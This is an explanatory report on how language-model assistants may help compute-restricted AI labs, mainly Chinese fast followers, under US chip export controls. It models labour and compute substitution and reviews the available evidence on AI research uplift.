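# Language-model help to fast-follower AI labs and state programs under compute restrictions

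## Fast followers, state programs and the kinds of help a language model gives

AI assistants built on large language models explain machine-learning methods, write the code that trains new models and run experiments with little supervision. Almost anyone with an account can use one, including companies and governments trying to catch up with the makers of the best models. Some of these users are short of computing power because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since 2022. People disagree about whether assistants help these users more than they help the leading labs. This matters to governments that restrict chip sales and to companies deciding whom their assistants should help.

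Suppose an engineer works at a lab with a few hundred advanced chips, while its largest rivals have hundreds of thousands. The lab is training a model too big for one chip, so its software splits the work across all the chips, which must exchange results after every step before starting the next. Three days in, the run freezes and every chip sits idle. The engineer pastes the error log and some of the code into an assistant and asks what went wrong. The assistant finds that one group of chips started its exchanges in a different order from the rest, so each side was waiting for the other. It proposes a fix of a few lines.

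Engineers at universities and banks ask for help with the same kind of freeze, and the request contains nothing secret. But fixing the freeze lets the lab use all its chips again, and it cannot easily get more. A rival with a thousand times the hardware, though, loses a thousand times as many chip-hours for every hour that a similar freeze lasts.

### Leaders, followers and states

A *frontier leader* is a developer whose best model is at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, is one. A *fast follower* is a developer that matches the leaders' results some months later, usually with less money or hardware. Moonshot AI of Beijing, which makes the Kimi models, closely fits this description. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that Moonshot rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers overseas providers,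 according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

A *state program* is AI development that a government directs or largely funds. China's current national build-out of AI data centres is an imperfect example, because it supplies computing power to many developers and does not train one national model. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by an intelligence company and a think tank, calls the build-out state-directed and says more than 250 AI data centres had been built or announced by mid-2024. That count comes from a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified before a US House committee, said that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at human-level general AI and mainly want AI in factories, hospitals and government services. Chan added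 that the country's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defence and attack.

The categories overlap. DeepSeek is a start-up, but people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that it is training its next flagship model on chips from Huawei, the company at the centre of Beijing's effort to replace American hardware. Not every follower is short of chips, since a European or American company can trail the leaders without facing export restrictions. Most of the evidence concerns Chinese labs because they are both behind and restricted.

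### What a large model takes

Building a large model takes chips, data, staff and know-how. Chips provide the processing power, usually called *compute*, to train the model and to run it whenever someone uses it. Data means text, code and images, and increasingly also examples written by other models. Know-how is harder to define. It includes knowing which mixture of data works, how to keep a training run stable for several weeks, and which published tricks fail at scale. Much of this is known mainly to people who have built large models before.

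US export controls apply almost entirely to compute. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, China has advantages in data, manufacturing capacity and human capital, and compute is one of the few scarce inputs that supply-chain controls can restrict. The Wall Street Journal similarly reported, in an article carried by Hindustan Times as *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, that China matches or beats the US in engineering talent and access to energy but is at least ten years behind in making the best chips. Chan noted that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2022.

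Some of the shortage comes from smaller budgets rather than the law. Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. A Chinese start-up with unrestricted access to American chips would still have trouble paying for as many as its US rivals own.

### The US chip rules from 2022 to 2026

The controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited China's ability to buy or make advanced computing chips. On 17 October 2023, BIS issued new rules that it described as reinforcing both limits. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports that BIS stopped testing how fast chips exchange data and adopted a measure of performance density, roughly the processing power packed into a given area of chip. The rules also extended licensing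 to 43 countries, to catch chips that reach China through third parties. In the same year, Washington stopped Chinese AI companies from ordering high-end Nvidia chips through overseas affiliates, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports that in December 2024 BIS added controls on more chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies data to an AI processor.

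These controls did not clearly cover renting chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS advice that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the export regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. Data centres went up in Southeast Asia, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips they accessed remotely in that region.

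US export policy both tightened and loosened during these years. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the export of advanced models' weights, or trained parameters. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* recorded. In January 2026 it eased controls further by agreeing to consider licences for selling Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the newest, to Chinese buyers, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. In June it used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models for some weeks. The American Action Forum attributes this to concerns about the models' cyber capabilities and a reported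 way around their safeguards.

By autumn 2026 rented chips made up a large part of China's supply. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank that wants tighter controls, put the share at 24 percent in October, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented chips provided about a fifth of all Chinese AI compute and a third of the compute that can train the most advanced models. The second share is higher because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than domestic ones.

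BIS (2026) announced the rule targeting this route on 15 November, and it took effect on 19 November. BIS stated, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that the rule followed days of scrutiny of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

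A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". The same limit applies to customers from other countries under a US arms embargo and from Macau, and a company's nationality is that of its ultimate parent. A chip's total processing performance is twice its peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores 15,832, so the National Law Review puts the limit at 758 H100s. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs rent the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it hard to avoid the limit by spreading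 a cluster over several buildings.

Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that BIS guidance of 1 December gave some of them until 17 February 2027. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-based companies. It also makes it harder for foundries outside China to produce Chinese-designed chips.

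How much of the route the rule closes is uncertain. Its text does not cover chips in data centres on US soil. Mint mentions an exemption for chips that run social media and other commercial services. ChinaTalk, which welcomed the rule, doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce it. BIS also maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited some of this renting, a position that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. Chinese companies are still treating the change as serious. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call that it "sets everyone back in China", according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

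### Four kinds of help

The simplest way an assistant helps a model developer is by explaining things, such as why a training run has become unstable, or how a mixture-of-experts model saves compute by using only some of its parameters for each piece of text. These explanations substitute for know-how the developer lacks. Much of the information is also in papers, manuals and public code, so the developer often gains speed more than access.

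Writing and debugging code goes further, because it gives the user working code. Examples include fixing the frozen training run and rewriting a slow routine so that the same chips finish the same work sooner. Some coding help replaces an engineer's hours (*labour-like help*), some gets more work out of the hardware (*compute-saving help*), and fixing the frozen run does both.

An assistant can also work as an agent. The user gives it a goal and access to machines, and it edits code, launches training jobs, reads the results and tries again. This is the closest thing to hiring more researchers, and it uses a lot of chips, both for the experiments and for running the agent, which is itself a large model. If a foreign company hosts the agent, the agent runs on that company's chips, so a restricted lab in effect gets a little extra compute along with the labour.

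Finally, the assistant's answers can become training data for another model, a practice called *distillation*. The lab wants the answers in bulk, as examples for its own model to imitate, and may never read them. Any single question can look like an ordinary request for help, so the practice is hard to spot from one conversation. Chan told Voice of America, in Lin's report, that blocking distillation hurts *post-training*, the stage that refines how a model performs particular tasks. Limits on rented compute do more damage to *pretraining*, the much larger run that gives a model its basic abilities.

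### What the assistant adds

The value of this help depends on what the user would have done without it. *Counterfactual uplift* is how much faster or better the work goes with an assistant than with the next-best model, person or published source available to the user. Say the engineer fixes the frozen run in one hour with the best assistant, in three hours with a free downloadable model, and in two days with manuals alone. The best assistant's uplift is two hours. The two-day figure is relevant only if the engineer has no other model to use, and a company like Moonshot has its own.

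Intuitively, labs with few chips should gain the most from a language model's help. They have no compute to waste and may have fewer experienced people to ask when a run fails, so each good answer should be worth more to them. Chan's testimony gives this some support. Chan said Chinese labs have had to make up for missing compute with algorithms and engineering, and that they put efficiency much closer to the centre of their research than American labs do, largely out of necessity. An assistant that is good at engineering would help with the work they depend on.

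The rival intuition is that language-model help is most useful to labs with enough compute to act on it, because ideas for better models have to be tested on chips. Feith, who argues for strict controls, makes the general point that training larger models and running more experiments both depend on large amounts of advanced compute. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that their research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly for lack of computing capacity. If their chips are already fully booked, an agent that proposes fifty more experiments mostly makes the queue longer, while a leading lab has the capacity to run them.

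None of this evidence isolates the effect of an assistant. The engineers who described a shortage of chips presumably had capable models to help them throughout, so their account shows that such help did not remove the bottleneck, but not how much slower the work would have gone without it. The scarcity argument also conflates a shortage of chips and money with a shortage of engineers. China's leading labs lack chips and money but have plenty of good engineers, so help that saves compute seems more valuable to them than help that adds labour. For a state program with few chips and few engineers, explanations and working code might help a great deal at first, until it too ran out of hardware to run the code on.

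## How to work out who gains most from the same help

Both intuitions about who benefits rest on an assumption about how far extra research labour can make up for missing compute. Economists make that assumption explicit with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The usual one for AI research is:

R = [aL^r + (1 − a)K^r]^(1/r)

R is research output, roughly the pace at which a lab improves its models. L is effective labour, which includes the lab's researchers and engineers plus the work AI systems do in their place. K is effective compute, the chips available for research multiplied by how efficiently the lab uses them. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on labour. Labour-like help raises L, and compute-saving help raises K.

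Most of the disagreement is about r, which determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r). If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. When r is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are *complements*, so a shortage of either one limits output. When r is positive, σ is above 1 and they are *substitutes*, so plenty of one can largely make up for a lack of the other. At r = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, R = L^a × K^(1 − a).

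### Labour's share of the gain

Suppose an assistant raises a lab's effective labour by 1 percent. Taking the logarithm of R and differentiating with respect to the logarithm of L gives the percentage by which output rises:

s = aL^r / [aL^r + (1 − a)K^r] = 1 / [1 + ((1 − a)/a) × (K/L)^r]

Labour's share of the gain is s. A 1 percent rise in effective compute raises output by the remaining 1 − s percent, because doubling both inputs doubles output. Apart from a and r, s depends only on K/L, the amount of compute per unit of labour.

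If r is negative, (K/L)^r shrinks as K/L grows, so s rises towards 1. Labour-like help is then worth most to a lab with many chips per researcher, because it is short of researchers. If r is positive, s falls as K/L grows, and labour-like help is worth more to a lab with few chips per researcher. If r is 0, s equals a for every lab.

In this example, two labs have the same effective labour, L = 1, and a = 0.5. The rich lab has K = 10 and the poor lab has K = 1. With r = −1, the rich lab starts with an output of 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.82. Doubling its labour raises output to 1/(0.25 + 0.05), or 3.33, a gain of 83 percent. The same doubling raises the poor lab's output from 1 to 1.33, a gain of 33 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

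| | Labour doubles: rich lab | Labour doubles: poor lab | Effective compute doubles: rich lab | Effective compute doubles: poor lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = −1 (σ = 0.5) | 83% | 33% | 5% | 33% |
| r = 0 (σ = 1) | 41% | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| r = 0.5 (σ = 2) | 21% | 46% | 73% | 46% |

Who gains most depends on the kind of help and on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If the two are complements, an assistant that acts like extra engineers favours the lab with more compute, while one that gets more out of each chip favours the lab with less. If they are substitutes, both results reverse.

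The sizes of the gains depend on the choice of units. Setting L and K to 1 for the poor lab assumes that it has a balanced mix of people and chips. It would be just as reasonable to assume that the rich lab is balanced and give the poor lab K = 0.1. With r = −1, doubling labour would then add 33 percent for the rich lab and only 5 percent for the poor one. The ranking stays the same, but the poor lab's gain changes so much that the table's 33 percent for it is not a forecast.

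The example also assumes that both labs have the same number of researchers. If the rich lab had ten times the researchers as well as ten times the chips, compute per researcher (K/L) would be equal, and both labs would gain the same percentage from either kind of help, whatever the elasticity. Which lab gains more therefore depends on compute per researcher, although total compute still affects which lab is ahead.

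### Counting the next-best tool

The table compares each lab with itself without any help, and few labs are in that position. Counterfactual uplift is a ratio:

U = (output with the assistant) / (output with the best alternative)

If the assistant multiplies effective labour by m and the best alternative multiplies it by n, then the uplift is U = R(mL, K) / R(nL, K). When m and n are close, this is roughly (m/n)^s. A leader whose own unreleased model is as good as the assistant has m = n, so its uplift is 1 and it gains nothing from access.

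Comparing the assistant with the next-best tool, instead of with no help at all, can reverse the ranking. Suppose r is still −1, the assistant doubles effective labour, and a free downloadable model multiplies it by 1.6. The poor lab gets 1.33 with the assistant and 1.23 with the free model, so its uplift is about 1.08. The rich lab has an equally good model in-house, so its uplift is 1. Compared with no help, language models give the rich lab a gain of 83 percent and the poor lab 33 percent, but access to this particular assistant helps only the poor lab. Someone deciding whether to restrict an assistant needs the comparison with the next-best tool. The comparison with no help is more useful for forecasting how much AI research as a whole will speed up.

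Researchers who run trials have had trouble with the same ambiguity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several meanings of "uplift" and recommends that studies state which system they tested, on which outcome, for which people and compared with what. Measuring the speed-up over working without AI gives m, but calculating U also requires n.

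It is easy to overstate m as well, because researchers do more than write code. *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, from the AI evaluation group METR, applies the same kind of formula to the split between coding and other work. Under that formula, an eightfold rise in code output gives the researcher an uplift of about 2.8. The σ there describes how coding and non-coding work substitute for each other, so it cannot be used as the σ between labour and compute.

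The gain also depends on where the assistant runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the compute that runs AI researchers from the compute that runs experiments. A lab that hosts its own agents has to supply both. If the agents that double a lab's effective labour occupy 0.2 units of K, again with r = −1, the poor lab has 0.8 units left for experiments and gains 14 percent instead of 33. The rich lab still has 9.8 units, so its gain barely changes. An assistant on someone else's chips therefore gives the poor lab an uplift of about 1.17 over running an equally good model of its own. This ignores the fee, which matters less to a lab that could not have spent the money on chips anyway.

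Agents can take up a fast-growing share of a lab's compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

### A bigger percentage gain need not close the gap

With r = 0.5, doubling labour raises output by 46 percent for the poor lab and 21 percent for the rich one. The ratio of their outputs falls from 4.3 to 3.6, but the absolute difference grows from 3.3 to 3.8 because the rich lab starts from a much higher level. If R is a pace of progress, the rich lab's lead grows faster than before.

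Equal percentage gains can also be confusing, because they can shorten the time a follower needs to reach today's frontier while making the capability gap grow faster. If a leader improves its models by 4 points a month and a follower 12 points behind improves by 2, the follower will reach the leader's present level in six months. If both labs get 50 percent more output, the follower gets there in four months, but the gap grows by 36 points over a year instead of 24.

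*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, makes the related point that a trick available to every lab leaves a ten-fold compute gap unchanged. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI doubts that compute-poor labs find new algorithms faster than their rivals, and notes that compute-rich and compute-poor labs copy each other. It expects efficiency gains, mainly from using stronger models' outputs, to narrow a ten-fold gap but not close it.

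A compute gap may matter less over time. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) compared a modelled developer with a constant budget of $1,000 to one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. A model's prediction error falls more and more slowly as compute grows, so the gap in error between the two developers first widens and then shrinks, even though the gap in compute keeps growing. The result assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, and their evidence on training was inconclusive.

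Evidence from released models suggests treating the frontier separately from everything behind it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, training compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance differences. Yet the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold over the same period. Better technique can help a follower a lot in reaching a level that others have already passed, but much less in catching up with a leader that keeps scaling up.

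### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies. They wanted to know whether AI systems that automate AI research could set off runaway progress without more chips, which also depends on σ. They assembled 27 yearly observations of four labs: OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024), and DeepSeek (2023–2024).

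The method relies on labs choosing the cheapest mix of people and chips for the research they want to do. If they do, then:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over these years, and Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how strongly labs shifted towards compute in response. Their estimate is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which rises to 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the data. On this estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes.

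They then tried a different measure of compute. As models grow, a useful test of a new idea may have to grow too, so research may depend less on raw processing power than on how many experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest training run. Dividing research compute by training compute gives that number, up to a constant. With this measure, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, the scarcer input alone determines output, so extra labour is useless to a lab that is short of experiments.

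Both numbers come from the same trend of labs spending a growing share of their budgets on compute. Raw compute was getting cheaper, so a rising share means that labs bought much more of it, as expected with substitutes. But experiments near the frontier were getting more expensive, because training runs grew faster than compute prices fell. Labs presumably spent a growing share on them despite the rising price because they could not do without them, which suggests complements. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two measures, though they point out that if raw compute were the right one, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the answer.

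Neither figure deserves much weight, because the data on research compute are thin. A press report put OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at a third of its training compute, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every lab in every year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong. Later evidence points to a very different ratio. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, reached a similar conclusion from the stock-market filings of MiniMax and Z.ai. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, only the constant would change, but both results would be biased if the true ratio drifted as models grew.

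The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it dropped to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They call their robustness results qualitatively similar, but who gains most from an assistant depends on whether the estimate is above or below 1. The 2.58 figure cannot hold everywhere either, because with a = 0.5 it implies that a lab with no chips would still produce about a third as much research as the balanced lab.

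The choice between raw compute and frontier experiments also matters for followers. A lab with a tenth of the chips that trains models a tenth of the size can run just as many experiments near its own frontier, so labour-like help could be worth as much to it as to a leader. If it tries to match the leaders' scale instead, it can run very few experiments, and extra labour does little for it. Compute-saving help also works differently for a lab that is catching up. A leader that doubles its efficiency will probably train a more capable model with the same chips, so the number of frontier experiments it can run doesn't change. A follower that doubles its efficiency while aiming at a level others have already reached needs only half the chips for its main run, and can run twice as many experiments at that scale.

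### Estimates from the wider economy

Before these figures existed, people in the debate used numbers from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, discusses an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, which corresponds to an r of about −0.4. It puts economists' estimates of r between −1.2 and −0.15, all of which imply complements.

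The note argues that AI research is less rigid than a factory. Researchers can run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software, while a washing-machine plant has few equivalent options. The note also finds it implausible that unlimited researchers of unlimited ability could speed up progress only about sixfold on fixed compute, as a low elasticity (r = −0.4) would imply. It settles on an r between −0.2 and 0, or a σ between 0.83 and 1. This range is based on judgement and conversations with AI researchers, not on measurement.

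This limit differs between labs. With r = −0.4, unlimited labour would multiply the output of the poor lab in the worked example by about 6 and that of the rich lab by about 23. The next table shows what each estimate implies for a doubling, keeping a = 0.5.

| Estimate | σ | Labour doubles: rich / poor | Effective compute doubles: rich / poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 2.58 | 17% / 47% | 78% / 47% |
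| Whitfill and Wu, other compute prices | 0.89 | 47% / 40% | 34% / 40% |
| Forethought, low end of its range | 0.83 | 51% / 40% | 29% / 40% |
| US manufacturing | 0.7 | 61% / 38% | 20% / 38% |

If σ is a little below 1, as Forethought believes, labour-like help favours the rich lab only slightly, and differences between the labs' next-best tools could easily matter more. The poor lab's gain barely changes from row to row because the example assumes that the poor lab is balanced.

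Forethought also argues that estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms invent new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Under export controls, a lab that suddenly loses chips may find that extra labour hardly helps. A few years later, it may have reorganised its research around small experiments, so that extra labour helps more. Chan's account of Chinese labs focusing on efficiency fits this pattern.

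### Estimates from budgets

Research spending gives a more direct estimate of s. If a lab minimises its costs, the last dollar it spends on staff adds as much output as the last dollar it spends on compute. Cunningham and colleagues show that s then equals labour's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guessed that compute makes up 59 to 75 percent of this spending at leading labs. At their central figure of 67 percent, labour's share is 33 percent, so 10 percent more effective labour would raise output by about 3 percent.

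Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending allows a rough comparison of labour's share of combined spending on research compute and staff. In the first three quarters of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff, so labour's share was 25 percent. Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of the year, for a share of 28 percent. According to press reports, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.9 billion on staff and other costs, so its labour share is at most 41 percent.

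At face value, labour-like help is worth more to Anthropic. But spending equals s only when a lab can buy all the chips it wants at the going price. When it can't, an extra chip is worth more than it costs, so the budget understates compute's share of the gain and overstates labour's. For a Chinese lab under export controls, 25 percent is therefore probably too high an estimate of labour's share. The same problem affects the DeepSeek observations in Whitfill and Wu's data.

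The budgets also raise doubts about the worked example's premise. MiniMax spent $3 on research compute for every dollar on staff, while Anthropic spent $1.40. Higher American pay explains some of the difference, since early-career researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI. Halving Anthropic's staff costs to adjust for pay raises its figure to about $2.80, close to MiniMax's. The true figure must be higher, because Anthropic's staff costs include other expenses. Still, a ten-fold gap in total compute could mean a much smaller gap in compute per researcher.

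### How small can a useful experiment be?

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether ideas tested on a few chips still work at full scale. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Half could have been developed on eight H100 chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise argues that some algorithmic advances improve models even at low levels of compute, so strict hardware controls would not stop progress. Both papers suggest that good researchers can make considerable progress with few chips, and therefore that developers short of compute can benefit from help that acts like extra research labour.

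Counting innovations gives a minor tweak the same weight as a major breakthrough. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few innovations that help more at larger scale may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. A lab that cannot train large models would gain less from these innovations, even if an assistant explained them perfectly.

Forethought has a good reply to the claim that researchers need near-frontier experiments. Over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments that anyone could run fell sharply, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This reply is weaker if larger training runs themselves produced part of that progress, which would be the case if the benefits of some innovations depend on scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*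 (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed and says it is unclear whether experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes the extreme assumption that experimental compute is the only research input, partly to keep the model simple. Under that assumption, labour-like help is worth nothing to anyone.

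Another criticism applies to every number so far. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* points out that the formula is static, combining this year's labour and compute into this year's output. But ideas accumulate, and a better algorithm found this year lets a lab get more out of next year's chips. Labour-like help can therefore raise effective compute after a delay, which matters most to a lab that cannot buy the equivalent compute. The formula can still be part of a model that tracks ideas over time, but a single year's comparison may understate how much an assistant helps a follower.

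Better data would help more than better formulas. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates inconclusive and suggest randomising labour as well, perhaps using AI agents in place of people to save money. They also suggest a cheaper option, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Asking managers at a leading lab and at a chip-restricted one would give a rough value of s for each.

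## How much language models speed up AI research, and for whom this has been measured

Many of the published figures on how much assistants speed up AI research come from the leading developers, which studied their own staff working with their own models. They report very large increases in code written and tasks completed, but much smaller increases in how fast the models improve.

### Figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

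The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, coding agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked. By October the average researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays a day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

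The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also estimated how often agents finished a task on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied a lot by type of work, as the table shows. Two of the table's figures come from a Russian news article about the same report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

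| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. The September edition also relied on an AI classifier to judge whether a task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that analysis needed at least one human intervention.

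OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its compute. These answers give a rough value for m, the factor by which an assistant multiplies effective labour. If a team with agents and 60 percent of its people would do as well as the full team without agents, m is 1/0.6, or about 1.7. In the Cobb-Douglas case, losing 40 percent of labour reduces output as much as losing 30 percent of compute when labour's share is about 0.41. Either loss then cuts output by 19 percent, so the agents raise output by about 23 percent, a modest gain for so many hours of agent time.

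Anthropic's estimated gain from AI depends heavily on what the company counts. In May 2026 its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with AI as without it. METR's formula from the previous section converts an eightfold rise in code into an uplift of about 2.8. Anthropic thinks its numbers probably overstate the true gain.

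Survey answers are guesses, and programmers have misjudged how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced developers used an AI coding tool called Cursor on open-source projects they already knew. SoylentNews reported that they expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent. They actually took 19 percent longer. Agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown is mostly of historical interest. But the developers were wrong about the direction of the effect even after doing the work, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the surveys at OpenAI and Anthropic.

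### Are the models themselves improving faster?

Google has reported a large speedup on a single task, but not across AI research and development as a whole. In April its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that one complex code migration had gone six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Six months later, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on that model, listed "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" as a main finding.

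*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) describes DeepMind's evidence on whether its AI progress had accelerated, including a survey of 12 senior staff and an internal index built from 92 tests. AI wrote more than 75 percent of DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed human work. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. This 30 percent increase was not statistically significant, so DeepMind could neither distinguish a moderate acceleration from chance nor rule one out. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and compute.

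OpenAI's data look similar. Its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Epoch AI estimates a gain of 14 points a year for frontier models since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17 percent higher, but the two rates cover different periods and OpenAI's compute was growing throughout, so the whole difference can't be credited to agents.

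Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reported that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times in late November that AI's help in building new models had sped up development. His claim may reflect a real change since the October report, because Google had released another model, Neon, in the meantime. But Mint gives no measurement of the speed-up, and Alphabet needs to reassure investors about its plan to spend roughly $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and other projects. The October report is better evidence because it rests on data and its finding was less flattering to the company.

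### Why faster tasks add up to less

Speeding up one part of a process saves little time overall if that part takes up a small share of the total. AlphaEvolve, a Google AI system that searches for better algorithms, improved a matrix-multiplication routine used to train Gemini by 23 percent, but total training time fell by only about 1 percent, according to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. If the routine ran 23 percent faster, it took about 19 percent less time, so it must have accounted for about 5 percent of total training time.

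The general formula, known as Amdahl's law, applies to research too. If a fraction p of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/k]

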